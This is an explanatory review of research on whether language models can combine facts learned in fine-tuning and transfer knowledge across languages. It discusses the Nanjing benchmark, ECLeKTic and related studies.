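LLaMA2-13B scored 100% on the Nanjing version, but if each prompt contained only the two facts needed for its question, there was only one birth year in it. The model could then have copied that year, or adjusted it by one in the hard version, without identifying whose birth year it was. The contrast between 100% and 5% may therefore overstate how well the model combines facts given in the prompt.

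More capable models do combine the two facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) hid two-fact chains among 16 decoys with the same relations and gave everything invented names. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-hop question correctly with reasoning turned off.

### Why known facts go unused

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether a model must see facts combined in training before it can combine them. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training texts also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The other group appeared only in plain biographies. Models trained without any combined texts recalled about 97% of single facts but answered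 only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly.

The researchers tried several formats for the combined texts. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the first group who were left out of the later fine-tuning. For the second group, accuracy never rose above 2%. In some conditions the models also forgot many single facts about the second group, which makes those failures harder to interpret. But one Llama-style model retained 99% of those facts and still answered only 1% of two-hop questions about the second group correctly, compared with 77% for the first. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations with particular people rather than a general method, which would also explain why 450 solved chains did not help with the other 243.

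In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on symbols. The model could answer a new two-hop question if the second fact had already served as the second step in some training example, even if it had seen the first fact only alone. If the second fact had appeared only alone, the model always failed.

The model fails some two-hop questions because training on single facts doesn't teach its upper layers to look facts up. During that training, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the model has worked out the bridge entity by the fifth layer, and the upper layers have to look up a fact about it. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves share the same weights, so that the text passed through the same layers twice, the model could answer all the kinds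 of two-hop question it had failed before. This may be why Llama could use Scala's creator but not Hay's birthplace. Its original training could have included text that combined Scala with other facts, whereas Hay's birthplace was new and, for the test chains, never part of a solved example.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) makes a related argument about full-sized language models. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model learns to say "Japan" when asked for her country. But to name her country's head of state, its middle layers need to represent "Lena Hart's country" the way they represent Japan when the model reads about Japan, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do this. Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers gave the bridge entity (in this example, Japan) instead of the final answer.

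To test this, Shi replaced the internal state at the bridge with the original model's representation of the correct entity. In one version of the test this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from at most 28% to about 55%, with no further training. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state at the same layer when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Reducing the term moves h towards e. Another term keeps the model's representations of other people's countries unchanged.

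On the benchmark that pairs one invented fact with one real one, the method raised Llama-3-8B's two-hop accuracy from 17% to 49%. The ceiling was 67%, which the model scored when the question named the entity linking the two facts. Rewarding the model for representing the word it should output, as Balesni and colleagues had tried, gave an accuracy of only 22%. This is good evidence that how a model stores a fact affects whether the model can use it.

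But the model already knew all of Shi's bridge entities. The original model has a useful representation of Japan to copy but none of Hay or BlissfulHarbor, so the method may not work when both facts are invented. The method also starts from a model that can state the bridge entity, and the Nanjing model could not do this when the bridge was a shared birth year. Shi's argument fits the A∧A→R task better, where the model could state both years but struggled to compare them without writing them down, although Shi did not test comparisons.

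### Successes with real facts and repeated patterns

Models do better when both facts come from their original training, but how much better depends on the facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country and only 5% when it was a year. A∧A→R also requires models to recall and compare years. In tests by Detkov and colleagues, the three models that answered every question correctly with the facts in the prompt answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, even though they knew every fact involved.

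Progress on such questions has been fast. One test from January 2026 used questions like "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" With filler in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right without a visible chain of thought, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. The filler was a count from 1 to 300, which gives a model more computation but no information. Without it, Gemini got 46%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so some hidden reasoning may have contributed. More recently, GPT-6 Astra has done much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-step questions of this kind, though it still fails some. These results make it very unlikely that language models are generally unable to combine facts from memory, but they don't show that the same models could combine two facts they had just learned through fine-tuning.

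Fine-tuned models can also infer a pattern from many examples, which researchers call inductive out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and it could then identify the city as Paris. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five models on where invented people lived and, for a fifth of those people, what language they spoke. The models then ranked French first or nearly first as the language of other people who lived in Paris. They also learned arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language, though usually less well. In both studies, many training examples point to the same conclusion, whereas inferring XenoGlimmer's birth year depends on finding one particular pair of facts.

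## Facts learned in English and asked for in another language

The seventh task in the Nanjing benchmark tests whether a model that learns a fact in English can use it in another language. Hu and colleagues treat this as a special case of A∧R→A, the pattern in the Biden and Hawking example, with translation as the relation. One training text gives XenoGlimmer's birth year as 2010. Another gives "XenoSchimmer" as the German translation of "XenoGlimmer". The test question, written in German, is what year XenoSchimmer was born. No training text gives a birth year for XenoSchimmer, so the model has to connect the German name with the English one and recall 2010.

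The paper reports this task for LLaMA2-13B-Chat only, in nine languages. In adjacent training, the translation followed the English name in brackets, as it often does on Wikipedia. One such text gives 1992 as the birth year of "MysticDawn (German: MystischerMorgen)". These are the scores in per cent, with chance at 5:

| Language | Separate | Adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| German | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Polish | 16.5 | 18.0 |
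| Russian | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Chinese | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| French | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Italian | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Japanese | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Hebrew | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Arabic | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Average | 9.6 | 11.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model can infer a small part of its knowledge in another language, and that translation may be a little easier to use than the other relations they tested.

Judging by the scores, each language probably had about 200 questions, as on the other birth-year tasks. German's 18% would then be 36 correct answers, compared with about ten from guessing. Neither that score nor Polish's 16.5% is due to luck. The other seven languages are harder to judge because they average only 7.4% after separate training. The researchers set the model to give its most likely answer every time, so it could have scored 7% or 8% by always giving the most common birth year in its training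 data, even if it had learned nothing else.

### Translating a name backwards

In the published example, the model learns to produce XenoSchimmer from XenoGlimmer, but the test question starts from XenoSchimmer. Nothing in this example requires the model to predict the English name, so if the link between the names were arbitrary, we would expect chance-level scores because of the reversal curse.

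But LLaMA2 could have worked out the English name without the translation it was taught, because "Schimmer" is an ordinary German word for a glimmer and the model had seen German text in its original training. So the above-chance scores aren't good evidence that the model reversed a learned fact, or even that it combined two facts from fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report a simple check, which would be to teach the model the birth years in English, leave out the translations and ask the same questions.

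Adjacent training raised scores in eight of the nine languages, but never by more than 3.5 points, and the German score stayed the same. This training should have made the task much easier, because the German name comes just before the year, so the model could learn to go straight from MystischerMorgen to 1992 without reversing or combining anything.

The English name in the same sentence may be the reason. Once the model can predict 1992 from "MysticDawn", the German name doesn't improve the prediction, so training does little to connect that name with the year. The change of language could also matter, since the training sentence is in English and the question is in German. Asking about MystischerMorgen in English would help separate these explanations.

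### Shared spelling

Both published German names resemble the English ones. XenoSchimmer begins and ends like XenoGlimmer, and MystischerMorgen shares its first five letters with MysticDawn. The model may have responded to a German name partly as if it were the English one, without translating it.

Word order might explain why French and Italian scored only 8.5%, lower than German and Polish, even though all four use the same alphabet as English. German and Polish usually put an adjective before its noun, as English does, while French and Italian usually put it after. A French translator would probably turn MysticDawn into something like AubeMystique, which starts with a different word, whereas a Polish name such as MistycznyŚwit would keep a similar opening. Russian, which has the same word order as Polish but a different alphabet, came third. Arabic and Hebrew, which put the noun first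 and use other alphabets, had the lowest scores after separate training.

This is a guess based on two published German names and the usual grammar of the other languages. Some names may also have stayed in English. If the model answered 90% of the questions about unchanged names correctly and guessed the rest, about 15% of names staying unchanged would be enough to produce the German score. Comparing the lists of names would test both ideas.

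Research on larger models supports the importance of script, but not the explanation based on word order. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) analysed how five reasoning models answered questions about local facts from around the world. It controlled for the model, the fact's original language and how well the model reads the language of the question. A correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely when the question used the same script as the fact's original language. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

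Studies agree less on how much of the problem comes from names. When Bandarkar and colleagues started a model's reasoning with the question's key name in its original language, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the others. For Qwen3-235B, this closed a little over a third of the gap between the two kinds of question. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) put the original names into the translated questions, which closed 60% to 70% of the gap between a fact's original language and other languages for Gemini 2.0 models.

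### English facts asked for in Persian

A model tested on real facts may have read the answer in both languages. To address this, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, chose 500 facts and deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of them from the Persian training data. They then took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 55 billion tokens of Persian text.

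To test a fact, researchers put five possible answers into Persian sentences and checked which sentence the model assigned the highest probability. The wrong answers were plausible, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian, but not much. Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 39.9% right in Persian. The English model scored 27.5% before its Persian training, which is a fairer baseline than the 20% expected from guessing. Across all 500 facts, accuracy in Persian was 32.4%, compared with 26.0% for the English model. A model trained on the complete Persian text got 59.7% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower accuracy, so the 39.9% score was lower because of the missing information, not the smaller amount of text.

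Transfer was better for subjects that the English text mentioned often. The transfer rate was close to baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, and 46% to 51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million. The Nanjing names were mentioned far less often than that. Oji and colleagues also replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the Persian name but contained none of the facts. Accuracy in Persian fell to 28.0%, so seeing the Persian name alone did not help.

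Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, ran an experiment closer to the Nanjing one. They used LoRA to train six open models on documents in one of five languages, then asked multiple-choice questions in the others. The documents covered films, music and sports matches from 2025, which were too recent for the models to have seen before. In the other languages, the models correctly answered 57% to 75% of the questions they had got right in the training language.

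These scores are much higher than the Nanjing ones, but each question had four options, so guessing gives 25%. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as the theme of a song's lyrics, and the study gives no baseline scores from untrained models. Transfer was lowest, at 47% to 64%, for sports questions, which might ask for the final score of a match. It was also weaker for Japanese and Chinese than for the European languages, and often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English.

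### Knowledge that models have but don't reach

The most widely used test of this kind is *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), which is built from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, has an article only on the German Wikipedia. The benchmark has 384 such questions, each translated into the other 11 languages. Other sources in a model's training data may still contain a fact in another language, so this is a weaker control than deleting sentences from that data.

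When the prompt contained only the question, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in both the original language and the other language 34.5% of the time. When the prompt also included the relevant Wikipedia text in its original language, this rose to 94.3%. As in the Nanjing experiments, the model could use facts in the prompt much better than those in its weights.

Many of the missing answers seem to be in the weights. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked models to consider where a fact came from, choose a language to reason in and then answer in the language of the question. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 15 percentage points, compared with 6 points for reasoning in the question's language. Their best method raised accuracy by 21 points, and none of the methods gave the models new information.

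Hu and colleagues did not try chain of thought on their translation task. It might have worked well, because the model was good at giving a person's birth year when prompted with the name used in training. A template that had the model first translate XenoSchimmer into XenoGlimmer would also show whether it fails at translating the name or at using the translation.

Piratla and colleagues argue that models often have the right answer in both languages but are less certain of it in the second. They asked each question ten times and averaged the replies. For about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, the averages in the two languages were roughly as close as two correct answers would be. But this doesn't explain the Nanjing scores. That model always gave its most likely answer, so if it had only been less certain of the right year, it should still have been correct much more often than 9.6% of the time.

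Facts can also be harder for models to recall in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave models factual questions originally written in Chinese, Korean or Arabic, along with English translations. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean and 68% in English. All four main models did better in the original language on the Chinese and Korean questions, but two did better in English on the Arabic questions.

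### Does transfer improve with scale?

Newer models have better scores on ECLeKTic. The "transfer" column below shows how often a model was right in another language when it was right in the original one. Both columns are percentages:

| Model | Right in both languages | Transfer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | Goldman and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | Goldman and colleagues |
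| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | Goldman and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6 | 77.0 | Google Research blog |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | about 79 | Piratla and colleagues |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro figures come from *ECLeKTic*, Goldman and Shaham's (2025) blog post about the benchmark. The transfer figure for GPT-5 is calculated from its score in both languages and its 64.6% accuracy in the original language.

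Model size explains only part of this progress. Goldman and colleagues tested seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that transfer rose quickly up to about 14 billion parameters, but was only about seven points higher in a model more than five times that size. The largest models still answered more questions correctly in both languages, mainly because they knew more facts in the original language. Guo and colleagues also found diminishing gains from size when they taught models new facts.

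GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ from their predecessors in training as well as size. Both can also reason before they answer, and Diskind and colleagues found that reasoning helps. Both models are from 2025, so the best current models may do better still. But even GPT-5's accuracy fell from 64.6% in a fact's original language to 58.6% in other languages.
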